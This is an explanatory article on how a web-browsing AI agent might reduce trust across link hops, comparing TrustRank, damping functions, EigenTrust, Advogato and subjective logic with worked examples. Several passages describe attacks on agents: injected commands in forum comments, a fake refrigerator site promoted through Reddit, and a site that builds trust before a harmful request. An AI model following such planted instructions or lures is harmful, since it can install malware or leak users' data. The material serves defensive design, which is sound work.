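# How an autonomous agent should reduce trust along the links it follows

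## What is an agent trusting when it follows a link?

A browsing agent is a program built on a language model that fetches web pages and takes actions for a user. Tasks such as comparing prices, compiling a reading list or finding software usually lead it away from its starting page. It may begin on a site that the user has good reason to trust and, a few links later, reach a page that nobody has vouched for directly. A link from a careful site is better evidence than no link, so some of the trust in the starting page should carry over, though probably not all of it.

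Attenuation means reducing trust as it passes along links. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed it to help search engines separate reputable pages from spam. Unlike a search engine, which only ranks pages, an agent may act on them.

### How an agent browses

*GapLeak* (2026), a study of privacy in web agents, describes their cycle as observe, plan, act. The software captures the browser's current state, as page code or a screenshot, and gives it to the language model with the user's description of the task. The model works out the next action, browser-automation software carries it out, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Search assistants mainly retrieve and summarise, but an agent also clicks buttons, fills in forms and submits data, so a bad page can do the user more harm than a wrong answer would.

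*Web fetch tool*, a page for developers, describes a simpler version in which Anthropic's model Claude searches the web, selects the most promising results, fetches their full text and writes an answer. If the user supplies an address, Claude can skip the search. The fetched pages contain links, and some tools extract these for the model. The browsing tool in *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), a paper on agents for long tasks, takes up to five addresses at a time and returns key findings, summaries and relevant external links. The agent then chooses a link and fetches that page. Each step from a page to one it links to is a link hop.

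Anthropic's fetch tool retrieves only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, which stops Claude from composing an address that contains private data. These include addresses in earlier fetch results, so anyone who writes a page that Claude fetches can add to the addresses Claude can fetch next. Developers can limit the tool to named domains or cap the number of fetches, but there is no cap by default.

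Fetched text then joins the user's request in the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it produces its next step. Formatting can mark which words came from a web page, but the model still reads the user's sentences and a stranger's in the same sequence. This makes prompt injection possible, where a model treats text in fetched content as an instruction. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise a forum page on which somebody has buried a command deep in the comments. A newer version of Anthropic's tool lets Claude write code that trims a page to what is relevant to the task before the text enters the context, but an injected instruction tailored to the task might well look relevant.

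### Believing, following and acting

Trusting a page can mean taking its statements as true, following its links, or letting it shape the agent's actions, such as which file it downloads, which command it runs, or which form it fills in with the user's details. An agent can easily trust a page in one of these ways without trusting it in the others. To check a rumour, for example, an agent has to open the page that spread it, but opening the page is no reason to believe it. Similarly, accepting a blog's explanation of an error message doesn't by itself justify running the blog's commands.

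OpenAI's rule for opening links covers only the risk that the request itself leaks private data, which can happen because an address can contain such data and the server that receives the request can log it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that its agents open an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already seen that exact address on the public web. Otherwise the agent tries a different site or the user gets a warning. OpenAI judged a list of well-known sites insufficient, partly because a link can start on a trusted domain and forward the visitor elsewhere. An address that passes the check is unlikely to leak the user's data, but OpenAI states that the page's content may still be untrustworthy or contain harmful instructions.

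Belief and action also differ because actions have stakes. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, a tutorial on how software can reason about trust, uses the example of an old rope. In a fire drill, a person who thinks the rope might break will refuse to climb down it from a third-floor window. In a real fire, the same person will probably use it. Their estimate of the rope, which Jøsang calls reliability trust, is the same in both cases, but their willingness to depend on it, which he calls decision trust, is higher in the fire because the alternative is worse. For an agent, the stakes tend to lower this willingness instead. A page that is probably right may be good enough to quote but not to install software from, since a wrong quotation is much easier to correct than a malicious installation.

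An agent can trust a linking source in two ways. Functional trust is trust that the source's own content is sound, and referral trust is trust that it points to other sound sources. A doctor earns functional trust by practising medicine well, but that is almost no evidence that a mechanic the doctor recommends is any good. The doctor can earn referral trust only by making good recommendations.

In Jøsang's example, Alice asks Bob for a good mechanic and Bob names Eric. Alice needs to trust Bob's recommendation (referral trust) and Eric's ability to fix her car (functional trust). Bob doesn't need to be able to fix cars himself. If Bob knows no mechanic and asks Claire, the result depends on Bob's judgement of Claire as an adviser and on Claire's judgement of the mechanic. Jøsang calls trust "only conditionally transitive" because everyone in the chain must be vouching for the same thing.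 If Alice trusts Bob with her child and Bob trusts Eric with his car, it doesn't follow that Alice should trust Eric with either.

A project's documentation can be accurate about its own program even if the links at the foot of the page are poorly chosen. A directory may hold no original content and still link reliably to good sites. Kleinberg's *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment*, from the late 1990s, presents a search algorithm based on this difference between the quality of a page's content and the quality of its links. The algorithm gives every page two scores, one as an authority on the topic and one as a hub that links to authorities. A page scores well as a hub if it links to many good authorities, and as an authority if many good hubs link to it.

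### The link as endorsement

Jøsang's chain works only if Bob tells Alice that he trusts Eric. It is doubtful that creating a link amounts to such a statement. Kleinberg's algorithm is based on the view that the creator of a link "has in some measure conferred authority" on the page it points to, but Kleinberg adds that many links exist only for navigation and that others are paid advertisements. Among pages gathered for the query "java", those with the most incoming links included two relevant sites, but also advertisements for Caribbean holidays and the home page of Amazon's bookshop.

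Kleinberg deleted all links between pages on the same domain, since most of them only help visitors move around a site. He also suggested limiting how many pages from one domain could count towards a single target. A template can put a line such as "This site designed by", with a link to the designer, at the bottom of every page on a site, and all those copies together are worth no more than one link.

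Google asks site owners to label paid links "sponsored", links in comments and forum posts "ugc" (for user-generated content), and other links they would rather not be associated with "nofollow". These labels are less useful to an agent than to a search engine. They sit in the page's code, and Anthropic's documented example of a fetched page is plain text, which has no obvious place for them. A missing label is also poor evidence of endorsement, because the site owner may have neglected to add one.

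Gyöngyi and colleagues observed that good pages seldom link to bad ones, a pattern they call approximate isolation, but they also described how spammers get around it. Spammers post links on good sites' unmoderated message boards. They also build honey pots, which are pages with useful content, such as copies of technical manuals, that honest authors link to without noticing the hidden links to spam. The researchers also suggest that people take less care over each link when a page has hundreds of links than when it has a handful.

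Even a sincere endorsement can go out of date, because the linked page may disappear. For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), Pew Research Center sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for each year from 2013 to 2023 and tried to open them. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) repeats the main findings that 38% of the pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later, as were a quarter of all pages that had existed at some point in the period. According to the news outlet Denver7, the Pew report also found that, on live sites, 23% of news pages and 21% of government pages had at least one broken link, and 11% of the references on Wikipedia linked to inaccessible pages.

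A dead link does an agent little harm. It is worse when an owner lets a domain lapse, somebody else buys it, and the old links still work. Pew's researchers were testing whether pages still existed, so they would probably have counted such a page as still existing.

### What the attacker can do

The attacker to worry about is an outsider who can publish pages, buy domains and post on open forums, but cannot edit well-run sites at will. Break-ins at well-run sites happen, and they matter most at the sites where the agent's trust starts, but they are harder than buying a domain or posting on a forum.

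*Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2011), a survey of attempts to manipulate search engines, makes a similar distinction between the closed web and the open web. The closed web is a small number of carefully maintained collections that a search engine can fully trust. The open web is nearly everything else, and anyone can publish anything there. The survey cites hand-labelled samples in which 70% of pages under .biz, 35% under .us and 20% under .com were spam. Those figures are old and concern spam aimed at search engines, but they show how easy it was to publish in bulk even then. The survey also notes that forums and wikis let outsiders place links of their choice on legitimate pages, so an attacker can get a link from a respectable site without controlling it.

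Experiments on agents have not needed a stronger attacker than this. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) registered a domain, built a website for an invented refrigerator, had Google index it and wrote Reddit posts that sent agents there. None of these steps required knowledge of machine learning.

*The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives its attacker control of public web content and no access to the victim's internal systems, although this attacker must learn the victim's workflow in advance. The attacker's site provides five rounds of correct help that the agent can check before it requests something harmful. A page can therefore be correct on every point the agent has verified and still be hostile.

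### A journey from A to E

Suppose a user wants installation steps for a program. The agent begins at page A, the project's official documentation. Page A is the seed, a source the agent trusts from the start and from which trust passes to other pages. The agent's trust in page A is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Label | What it is | How the agent gets there | Outgoing links |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The project's official documentation (the seed) | Starting point | 20 |
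| B | A forum thread | Link on A | 50 |
| C | A personal blog | Link on B | 10 |
| D | A redirect on a well-known company's domain | Link on C | None; it forwards the visitor |
| E | A download page on a domain registered last week | Forwarded from D | Not needed |

The route has three link hops (A to B, B to C, and C to D) and one redirect hop (D to E). In a redirect hop, one address automatically forwards the agent to another before any page appears.

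The project's maintainers may have chosen to link to the thread, but they did not choose the 50 links inside it, any of which a stranger could have posted. The blog's author presumably chose the link on C, at least when it was posted. If D's address is an open redirect, which forwards visitors wherever the link's author chooses, the company behind D may never have heard of E.

E could be legitimate, since new projects need new domains and a developer who had just moved the downloads might leave the same trail. But an attacker could also leave that trail with a week-old domain, a blog and one forum post, without changing the documentation at A.

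At C, the agent has to decide whether to follow the link. If it does, it must decide whether to believe that the steps on E are the right ones for this program, and then whether to run E's installer on the user's machine. A fetch result in Anthropic's format would supply the page's address, content and retrieval time. It has no field for the pages in between, so the agent can take the route into account only if the earlier results are still in its context or the surrounding software has kept a record.

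## Which formulas reduce trust with each link?

Even with a full record of the route from A to E, the agent's software needs a rule to turn it into a score. Most candidates date from 1998 to 2006, when search engines were fighting link spam and file-sharing networks were full of fake files. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) classes two of them, TrustRank and EigenTrust, as early reputation models and describes a later shift towards machine learning on large datasets. The older rules have the advantage that anyone can check by hand how they produce a score.

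### A limit on the number of links

A hard cut-off accepts every page within M links of a good seed. In Gyöngyi and colleagues' version, a human expert first checks a few seed pages and scores each one 1 for good or 0 for bad. An unchecked page scores 1 if it can be reached from a good seed in at most M links without passing through a page the expert rejected. Any other unchecked page scores 1/2, which represents a lack of information.

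The paper illustrates the rule on an invented web of seven pages, where pages 1 to 4 are good and pages 5 to 7 are spam. The expert approves pages 1 and 3 and rejects page 6. Page 2 is one link away from the good seeds, page 4 is two links away, and page 5 is three links away because page 4's author linked to it by mistake. With M = 1 the rule accepts three of the four good pages, and with M = 2 it accepts all four. With M = 3 it also accepts page 5 and gives it the same score as the good seeds.

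Levien (2004), in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, notes that systems using X.509, the standard behind website certificates, use a variation of this cut-off. A certificate is a signed, deliberate statement about one other party, whereas a web link may come from an advertisement or a stranger's comment. One path of two web links can therefore be far safer than another, but the cut-off gives both the same score.

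### Dampening

Dampening multiplies trust by a fixed factor β below 1 at each link, so a page n links from the seed scores βⁿ. With β = 0.85, the score is 0.85 after one link, 0.72 after two, 0.61 after three and 0.44 after five.

These numbers can be read as probabilities under strong assumptions. Suppose a page has an 85% chance of being good whenever a good page links to it, whatever the link, and bad pages never link to good ones. A page three links away is then good with probability 0.85³, or 0.61. In fact, spam pages often link to good ones, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. The assumption that all links are equally reliable is more doubtful. Dampening reduces trust by the same 15% whether the project's maintainers chose the link or a stranger posted it on a forum.

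If several links lead to the same page, the rule also needs a way to combine the trust they pass on. Suppose a seed links to pages 2 and 3, and page 2 also links to page 3, so that page 3 is one link from the seed by one route and two by the other. Gyöngyi and colleagues suggest taking either the maximum, 0.85, or the average, 0.79. If the average is used, the extra link from page 2 lowers page 3's score, so a rival could harm a good page by linking to it from a poor one. An extra link never lowers the maximum, but ten independent recommendations then count for no more than the best of them.

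Levien describes a metric by Maurer that uses probabilities instead. Each link has a probability of being sound, and a page's score is the probability that at least one path made up entirely of sound links leads to it from the seed. In the same example, the direct link fails 15% of the time and the longer route 28% of the time, so page 3 scores 1 − 0.15 × 0.28, or 0.96. This calculation is correct only if the routes fail independently, which they won't if one spammer placed the links on both.

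### Splitting

With splitting, a page p that has trust T(p) and ω(p) outgoing links passes T(p)/ω(p) to each page it links to. A page that receives several shares adds them up. In an example from Gyöngyi and colleagues, two seeds with trust 1 link to the same page. One seed has two links and the other has three, so the page scores 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. If the rule also dampens trust by multiplying each share by 0.85, the page scores about 0.71. The sum can exceed 1 when many seeds link to one page, and the scores then need rescaling.

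Gyöngyi and colleagues justify splitting by observing that people take less care over each link as the number of links grows. *Generic Damping Functions for Propagating Importance in Link-Based Ranking* (Baeza-Yates, Boldi and Castillo, 2006) gives a different reason. A page's author can easily add any number of links, so without a limit the page could pass on as much score as the author liked. Splitting divides the page's score among its links, so it can't pass on more than it received.

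Only the argument about care concerns the quality of the linked pages, and it doesn't show that trust should fall in exact proportion to the number of links. A well-kept directory with 50 good entries passes a fiftieth of its trust to each, while a careless page with one link passes all of its trust to that link's target. Baeza-Yates and colleagues mention that a ranking could weight links unequally, such as by their position on the page or by whether they lead to another site. An agent could give a link in a forum comment less weight than one in an installation guide.

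### TrustRank

TrustRank combines splitting with dampening. Gyöngyi and colleagues obtained it by changing one term of PageRank, the formula from 1998 that Google used to score the importance of web pages:

r(p) = a · Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − a)/N

Here r(p) is the score of page p, and the sum runs over every page q that links to p. Each q contributes its own score divided by its number of outgoing links, and the factor a, usually 0.85, reduces the total. N is the number of pages on the web, so the last term gives every page the same small base amount.

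Levien describes the same calculation as a random walk. A surfer starts on a random page and at each step either stops, with probability 0.15, or follows a random link. A page's score is the probability that the walk ends there, and an average walk covers 5.67 links.

The equal starting amount makes PageRank a poor measure of trust, since a spammer's pages receive it too. TrustRank gives it only to good seeds:

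t = a · T · t + (1 − a) · d

- t is the list of trust scores, one for each page.
- T is a table with a row and a column for every page. The entry in row p and column q is 1/ω(q) if q links to p, and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying T by t splits each page's score among its links and adds up what every page receives.
- a is the dampening factor.
- d is a list that divides a total of 1 equally among the good seeds and gives every other page 0.

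Since t appears on both sides of the formula, the computer starts with t = d and applies the formula repeatedly. Gyöngyi and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds with a = 0.85 on their seven-page web. This time the expert checked pages 2, 4 and 5 and rejected page 5, so pages 2 and 4 started with 0.5 each.

In the first round, page 2 sends 0.25 to page 3 and 0.25 to page 4, while page 4 sends its whole 0.5 to page 5, its only link. Dampening reduces these amounts by 15%, and each seed receives a fresh 0.075. Page 5 now has 0.425, more than any other page. The scores shift for several more rounds and then settle.

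| Page | Type | Links to | Score after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Good, seed | 3 and 4 | 0.18 |
| 3 | Good | 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | Good, seed | 5 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Spam | 6 and 7 | 0.13 |
| 6 | Spam | 3 | 0.05 |
| 7 | Spam | None | 0.05 |

Page 5 scores higher than page 3, a good page, because a seed has a mistaken link to page 5 and no other links to divide its trust among. The expert had already rejected page 5, but TrustRank uses the expert's checks only to find good seeds. The cut-off rule would have kept page 5 at 0 and blocked every path through it. An agent that used TrustRank would therefore need a separate list of known bad pages.

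Page 1 scores zero because it is not a seed and no page links to it. Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 2003 data from the search engine AltaVista, in which more than a third of the 31 million sites also had no incoming links. All of those outside the seed set scored zero. TrustRank still kept nearly all spam out of its highest ranks.

The value 0.85 is a convention from PageRank, not a measurement of how often good pages link to good ones. Kollias and Gallopoulos report in *Multidamping simulation framework for link-based ranking* that some studies favour a value near 0.5, which would leave only 0.13 after three links. Baeza-Yates and colleagues recommend a lower value for smaller collections of pages, where paths are shorter. They calculate that if 0.85 suits a web of 11.5 billion pages, 0.76 should behave similarly on a million. There is no obvious reason why the chance that a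 link leads to a good page would depend on the size of the collection, so an agent shouldn't treat 0.85 as that chance.

### Other rates of decay

Baeza-Yates and colleagues separated the two parts of PageRank by writing a page's score as a sum over all the paths that lead to it. Each path contributes

damping(n) × 1/(ω₁ · ω₂ · … · ωₙ) × 1/N

where n is the number of links in the path and ω₁ to ωₙ are the numbers of outgoing links on the pages along it, leaving out the target. The product of link counts does the splitting. The damping function depends only on the path's length, so a designer can change how quickly trust falls with distance and leave the splitting alone. They compared three kinds of function, each with weights that add up to 1 over all lengths from zero upwards:

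- The exponential function, (1 − a) · aⁿ, is the one in PageRank.
- The linear function, 2(L − n)/(L(L + 1)), falls by the same amount with each link and reaches zero at length L.
- The hyperbolic function, 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), is the average of the exponential function over all values of a from 0 to 1, so it spares the designer the choice of a. A more general version makes the weight proportional to 1/(n + 1)^β, where a larger β means a faster fall.

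The table gives the weights for a = 0.85 and L = 8. The percentages are relative to the weight at length zero, which is the starting page's weight.

| Links in the path | Exponential | Linear | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.128 (85%) | 0.194 (88%) | 0.167 (33%) |
| 2 | 0.108 (72%) | 0.167 (75%) | 0.083 (17%) |
| 3 | 0.092 (61%) | 0.139 (63%) | 0.050 (10%) |
| 4 | 0.078 (52%) | 0.111 (50%) | 0.033 (7%) |
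| 5 | 0.067 (44%) | 0.083 (38%) | 0.024 (5%) |

The exponential and linear functions are close over five links. The hyperbolic function drops steeply at first and then flattens, so from 32 links onwards it gives more weight than the exponential.

To see which formula fits the web, Baeza-Yates and colleagues picked 200 pages at random from 18 million in the .uk domain and traced the links backwards. They compared the wording of 12,000 pairs of pages at each distance from one to five links. Similarity fell in almost a straight line, and a linear function with L at 8 or 9 fitted better than an exponential one. The researchers mention another study in which a different measure of similarity fell faster. Similar wording is evidence that two pages share a topic, but a fake download page may copy its wording from the real one.

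The shape of the function matters little for ranking pages. With suitable parameters, exponential and hyperbolic functions put the pages of the British web in nearly the same order. The choice matters more when an agent needs to judge a single page, because after three links one function leaves 61% of the starting weight and another leaves 10%.

Baeza-Yates and colleagues also mention, but do not explore, a damping function that depends on which pages a path goes through. That would suit the path from A to E, where the open forum at B is probably a better reason for doubt than the number of links.

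### Rules from social networks

Members of a social network can state whom they trust, which is firmer evidence than a hyperlink. On file-sharing networks, a user's computer, or peer, can also judge others from its own experience. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, uses this experience to steer people away from fake files. Each peer subtracts its unsatisfactory downloads from its satisfactory ones for every other peer and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides each result by the sum of them all. If a peer's only positive results are 8 for Ann's computer and 2 for Ben's, its trust is 0.8 in Ann's and 0.2 in Ben's.

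To judge a stranger, the peer multiplies its trust in each acquaintance by that acquaintance's trust in the stranger, and adds up the products. If Ann's computer has a trust of 0.5 in the stranger and Ben's has 0.1, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. Extending the calculation to friends of friends, and so on outwards, eventually gives every peer the same list of scores. In TrustRank's notation the final formula is

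t = a · Cᵀ · t + (1 − a) · p

where row i of the table C holds peer i's trust in the others, Cᵀ is that table with rows and columns swapped, and p shares a total of 1 among peers known from the start to be trustworthy. EigenTrust is therefore very close to TrustRank, except that it splits trust in proportion to past experience.

EigenTrust assumes that peers who provide honest files also give honest opinions of others, which treats functional trust as evidence of referral trust. Its scores are also purely relative, and Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that they have "no absolute interpretation". A peer whose good downloads all came from one source gives that source a trust of 1, whether there was one download or a thousand. A score of zero can mean either bad experience or none.

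*The Trust Fabric* (Balija, Singal and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed the same kind of formula for networks of AI agents. However, it doesn't swap the rows and columns, and each row of its table adds up to 1. So if all agents start with equal base trust, which is one of the suggested options, they all end with equal scores, no matter who trusts whom.

Appleseed, which Cai-Nicolas Ziegler and Georg Lausen published in 2004, adapts spreading activation, a psychological model of how one idea brings related ideas to mind. The user puts a quantity of energy, representing trust, into the network. Each person it reaches keeps part of it as a trust score and passes the rest to the people they trust, in proportion to the strength of that trust. With a spreading factor of 0.85, a person who receives 100 units keeps 15 and passes on 85. If they trust one friend at 0.9 and another at 0.3, the friends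 receive about 64 and 21 units. In the full algorithm, every person also returns a share to the user, which favours people close to the user in the network. Energy that arrives by several routes adds up, and the final scores depend on how much the user put in.

Advogato, a website for free-software developers, limited how many people each member could bring in. Levien developed its rule from a metric based on network flow, which he and Aiken had proposed in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (1998). Trust flows from the seed, and each account has a capacity that shrinks with its distance from the seed. Levien's diagram shows an account with a capacity of 9, which uses one unit for its own acceptance and can pass on 8. An algorithm finds the largest possible total flow, and the site accepts every account that receives its one unit.

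An account that can pass on two units may certify a hundred people, but it can bring in at most two. Splitting the units among all hundred would instead give each a tiny score. The rule resists attack because it limits how many people an account can bring in. An account needs only one unit to get in, so having several certificates gives it more ways to get in but doesn't raise its score. Advogato repeated the calculation for each of its three ranks, Apprentice, Journeyer and Master.

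In *Generating Predictive Movie Recommendations from Trust in Social Networks*, Golbeck used distance to choose whose ratings to use. On the website FilmTrust, members rated films and stated how much they trusted their friends' taste. To predict a member's opinion of a film, the site looked first for friends who had rated it, then for friends of friends, and stopped at the nearest distance where it found any. It kept only the people with the highest trust at that distance and averaged their ratings, weighted by trust.

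The site estimated a member's trust in people they hadn't rated directly with TidalTrust, an algorithm from Golbeck's 2005 thesis *Computing and Applying Trust in Web-based Social Networks*. TidalTrust finds the shortest paths to a person, keeps the strongest of them, and averages the trust ratings at their far end, again weighted by trust. If Alice trusts Bob at 9 and Bob trusts Dana at 8, and there is no other path, Alice's estimated trust in Dana is 8. The extra link doesn't lower the estimate, because the average of one rating is the rating itself. Under this rule, an agent with only one path would adopt the last page's rating of the target.

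FilmTrust's predictions were no more accurate than a plain average overall, but they were more accurate for members whose opinion differed from the average by at least half a star. This makes sense for films, where a friend's taste can be a better guide than the majority's, whereas an installer's safety doesn't depend on the user's taste.

### Scores for the journey

On the path from A to E, page A has 20 links, B has 50 and C has 10. In the table, the redirect from D to E is assumed not to reduce trust, so E has the same score as D, which is three links from the seed.

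| Rule | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off after two links | 1 | 1 | Excluded |
| Dampening at 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Hyperbolic damping, seed set to 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Splitting | 1/20 | 1/1,000 | 1/10,000 |
| Splitting with dampening at 0.85 | 0.043 | 0.00072 | 0.000061 |

Under the cut-off rule of Gyöngyi and colleagues, E is excluded and gets a score of 1/2, which means there is no evidence for or against it. With a limit of three links, E would get the full score of 1.

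Dampening gives E a score about 6,000 times higher than splitting does, so the two scores can't both be the probability that E is sound. A split score can't be a probability. Suppose A's maintainers had checked all 20 pages they linked to and found them all excellent. Splitting would still give each page 0.05. If the maintainers then deleted half the links, the remaining pages' scores would rise to 0.1, although nothing about those pages had changed.

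Gyöngyi and colleagues set out two standards for trust scores. Under the ideal standard, a page's score is the probability that it is good, so 70 out of 100 pages with a score of 0.7 are good. The weaker standard requires only that a page with a higher score is more likely to be good. Split scores can at best meet the weaker standard, even after rescaling. Dividing every score in the seven-page example by the highest gives page 4 a score of 0.84, although the expert has approved it, and page 5 a score of 0.72, although it is spam.

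Split scores are still useful for choosing between pages. Suppose another download page is also three links from A, but the two pages in between have only five links each. That page would score 1/20 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/500, which is 20 times E's score, so the agent might reasonably try it first. Using split scores with a fixed threshold would make much less sense. If the agent ran installers only from pages that scored above 0.5, splitting would rule out every page that A links to, including the project's own download page.

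Dampening gives 0.61, which at least looks like a probability. But any page three links from A would get the same score, and that score depends entirely on a factor taken from search ranking.

### One path or the whole graph

The journey's scores come from a single path, but most of these algorithms need the whole link graph. TrustRank's score for E includes a share from every page that links to E, and those pages' scores depend on the pages that link to them. Gyöngyi and colleagues could calculate this because they had AltaVista's crawl of several billion pages. Advogato had all its members' certificates and published the whole graph, according to *Advogato trust network (2014)* in Netzschleuder's catalogue of network data. An agent usually has only the pages it has fetched, which contain their outgoing links but no list of incoming ones.

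How much an agent can infer from a single path depends on the rule. With a cut-off, or with dampening and the maximum, an undiscovered route could raise E's score but never lower it, so the score from the agent's own path is a minimum. Splitting also gives a minimum before any rescaling, since other links can only add shares. With an average, an undiscovered link could raise or lower the score. Under Advogato's rule, the agent can infer very little from one path, because other accounts may already have used up the capacity along it.

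Levien calls a rule monotonic if adding links never makes it reject something it would otherwise accept. A monotonic rule can work from a small part of the graph, which would suit an agent, but Levien argues that such rules resist attack poorly. Advogato's rule is not monotonic and requires knowing the entire graph.

An agent could get some of the missing links from elsewhere. Baeza-Yates and colleagues cite work that estimated a page's PageRank from nearby pages, with an average error of 30% when it used pages one link away, 20% at two links and 10% at three. This method requires a list of incoming links. Search engines have such lists, but a page's position in their results is not a trust score, because their rankings combine links with many other signals.

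Common Crawl, the public archive that Pew sampled, also publishes graphs of the links between hosts and between domains. Scores computed from these graphs would be the same for the thread at B and every other thread on its forum. Gyöngyi and colleagues also worked with whole sites and had this problem with sites that hosted many people's personal pages. They left those sites out of their test sample because they couldn't call any of them simply good or bad.

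A published graph would help even less with E, whose domain is a week old. A graph from before last week has no entry for E, and a new crawl that found no links to E would give it a TrustRank score of zero, the same as page 1, which is a good page.

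## Does distance from a good source predict a bad page?

Reducing trust with distance only makes sense if pages further from a good source are more often bad. Gyöngyi and colleagues argued that they are. In their invented web of seven pages, the chance of reaching a good page drops from 1 within two links of the good seeds to 2/3 within three. But they chose to include the one mistaken link that causes this drop, so the example can't show how quickly trust should fall on the real web.

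The trust score needs a definite meaning before anyone can test whether distance predicts a bad page. The most useful meaning is the probability that a page is good, because people can check it by counting how many pages with a given score are good.

### A model with two kinds of page

Suppose every page is either good or bad and the agent picks its links at random. Let g be the probability that a link on a good page leads to a good page, and b the probability that a link on a bad page leads to a good one. If the current page is good with probability x, the next page is good with probability

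g · x + b · (1 − x)

If the agent keeps following links, this probability settles at a value p, which another link no longer changes. Solving p = g · p + b · (1 − p) gives

p = b / (1 − g + b)

Each link multiplies the gap between the current probability and p by g − b. The seed is certainly good, so the gap starts at 1 − p, and the page k links away is good with probability

p + (1 − p) · (g − b)ᵏ

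If g = 0.95 and b = 0.2, then p is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, and each link shrinks the remaining gap to three quarters of its size. The probability of a good page is 0.95 after one link, 0.91 after two, 0.88 after three and 0.85 after five. It levels off at 0.8 rather than falling to zero because an agent on a bad page can still follow a link to a good one.

If b = 0, bad pages never link back to good ones. Then p is also 0 and the formula becomes gᵏ, which is plain dampening with g as the factor. But Gyöngyi and colleagues point out that spammers have reasons to link to good pages, since those links can make a honey pot more convincing or raise the spammers' own scores as hubs.

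The model treats all links on good pages alike, but g and b can differ from page to page. On the journey from A to E, suppose g is 0.98 for the project's documentation, 0.7 for the forum and 0.95 for the blog, with b = 0.2 throughout. The forum thread at B is then good with probability 0.98, the blog at C with probability 0.69, and the last page with probability 0.72, if the redirect changes nothing. Nearly all the drop comes from following the forum's link to the blog. The probability then rises slightly because 0.69 is below 0.8, the level towards which links on ordinary pages pull it.

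That rise would be a mistake if an attacker owned the blog. Ordinary spammers may link to good pages for their own reasons, but an attacker who wants the agent to reach E will link to E. With b = 0 for the last link, the probability falls to 0.66 instead of rising.

### What trust decays towards

Far from the seed, the score is close to p, so p determines how much the agent trusts pages about which the seed provides no evidence. Dampening sets p to 0. One alternative is 1/2, the score Gyöngyi and colleagues gave to unchecked pages under their cut-off rule. Another is the base rate, the share of good pages among those the agent would reach if it followed links for a long time. The table uses g = 0.95 in every column and changes only b.

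| Links from the seed | Towards 0 (b = 0) | Towards 1/2 (b = 0.05) | Towards 0.8 (b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The choice hardly matters over three links. The reliability of each link, g, matters far more. With b = 0, lowering g from 0.95 to 0.85 reduces the score after three links from 0.86 to 0.61. An agent that seldom follows more than three links should therefore give more attention to g than to p.

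On longer paths, the choice of p does matter. If the score is the probability that a page is good, a limit of 0 would mean that any page with no connection to a seed is certainly bad, which is false of the web. Zero makes sense only if the score measures how much support a page has from trusted sources. As a probability, one half is not neutral, because it would mean that half of all unknown pages are bad.

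The base rate is the right limit for a probability, but it depends on which pages one counts. In Gyöngyi and colleagues' test sample, 82% of the sites they could classify were good. *Know your Neighbors*, by Castillo, Donato and colleagues, used a 2006 collection of British hosts (a host is everything under one host name, such as www.example.co.uk). Of the hosts labelled either normal or spam, 74% were normal. In the older .biz samples, most pages were spam. These figures cover only spam, and a page that isn't spam can still give the wrong installation steps, so the base rate for correct answers must be lower.

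### Lost trust as uncertainty

A probability of 0.8 can come from a hundred checked pages or from a guess. Jøsang's subjective logic separates the two cases by describing trust with three numbers that add up to 1. Song and Barber list them as belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

Jøsang passes trust along a chain by discounting, which means weighting an adviser's opinion by one's belief in the adviser. Suppose the agent's opinion of the adviser is (B₁, D₁, U₁) and the adviser's opinion of a page is (B₂, D₂, U₂), in the order belief, disbelief, uncertainty. In the usual form of the rule, the agent's opinion of the page is then

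- belief = B₁ · B₂
- disbelief = B₁ · D₂
- uncertainty = D₁ + U₁ + B₁ · U₂

If every opinion in the chain is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the result is (0.64, 0.08, 0.28) after two links and (0.512, 0.064, 0.424) after three. Belief shrinks as it does under dampening, but disbelief shrinks too, and what both lose is added to uncertainty. To get a single probability, Jøsang multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the result to the belief. The page three links away gets 0.512 + 0.8 × 0.424 = 0.85 with a base rate of 0.8, and 0.72 with a base rate of 0.5.

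Discounting therefore moves the score towards the base rate, much as the two-state model does, and also records how much of the score is guesswork. The two methods differ in how they treat links from bad pages. If the agent is sure that a page is bad, discounting ignores that page's links and gives their targets the base rate of 0.8. In the two-state model, the same links lead to good pages only 20% of the time, so they count as evidence against their targets. The two-state model fits better if bad pages tend to link to other bad pages.

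Niu, Liu and Yang, in *Trustworthy Website Detection Based on Social Hyperlink Network Analysis*, used a variant of subjective logic to rate a website by the sites it links to. If a site links to 7 sites known to be good, 1 known to be spam and 9 unlabelled, they add 3 to the unlabelled count to allow for limited evidence, then divide each count by the new total of 20. The site gets a belief of 0.35, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.60. An agent with a list of known sites could calculate this from a site's own pages, without knowing who links to it. But a spammer can improve the result just by linking to well-known good sites.

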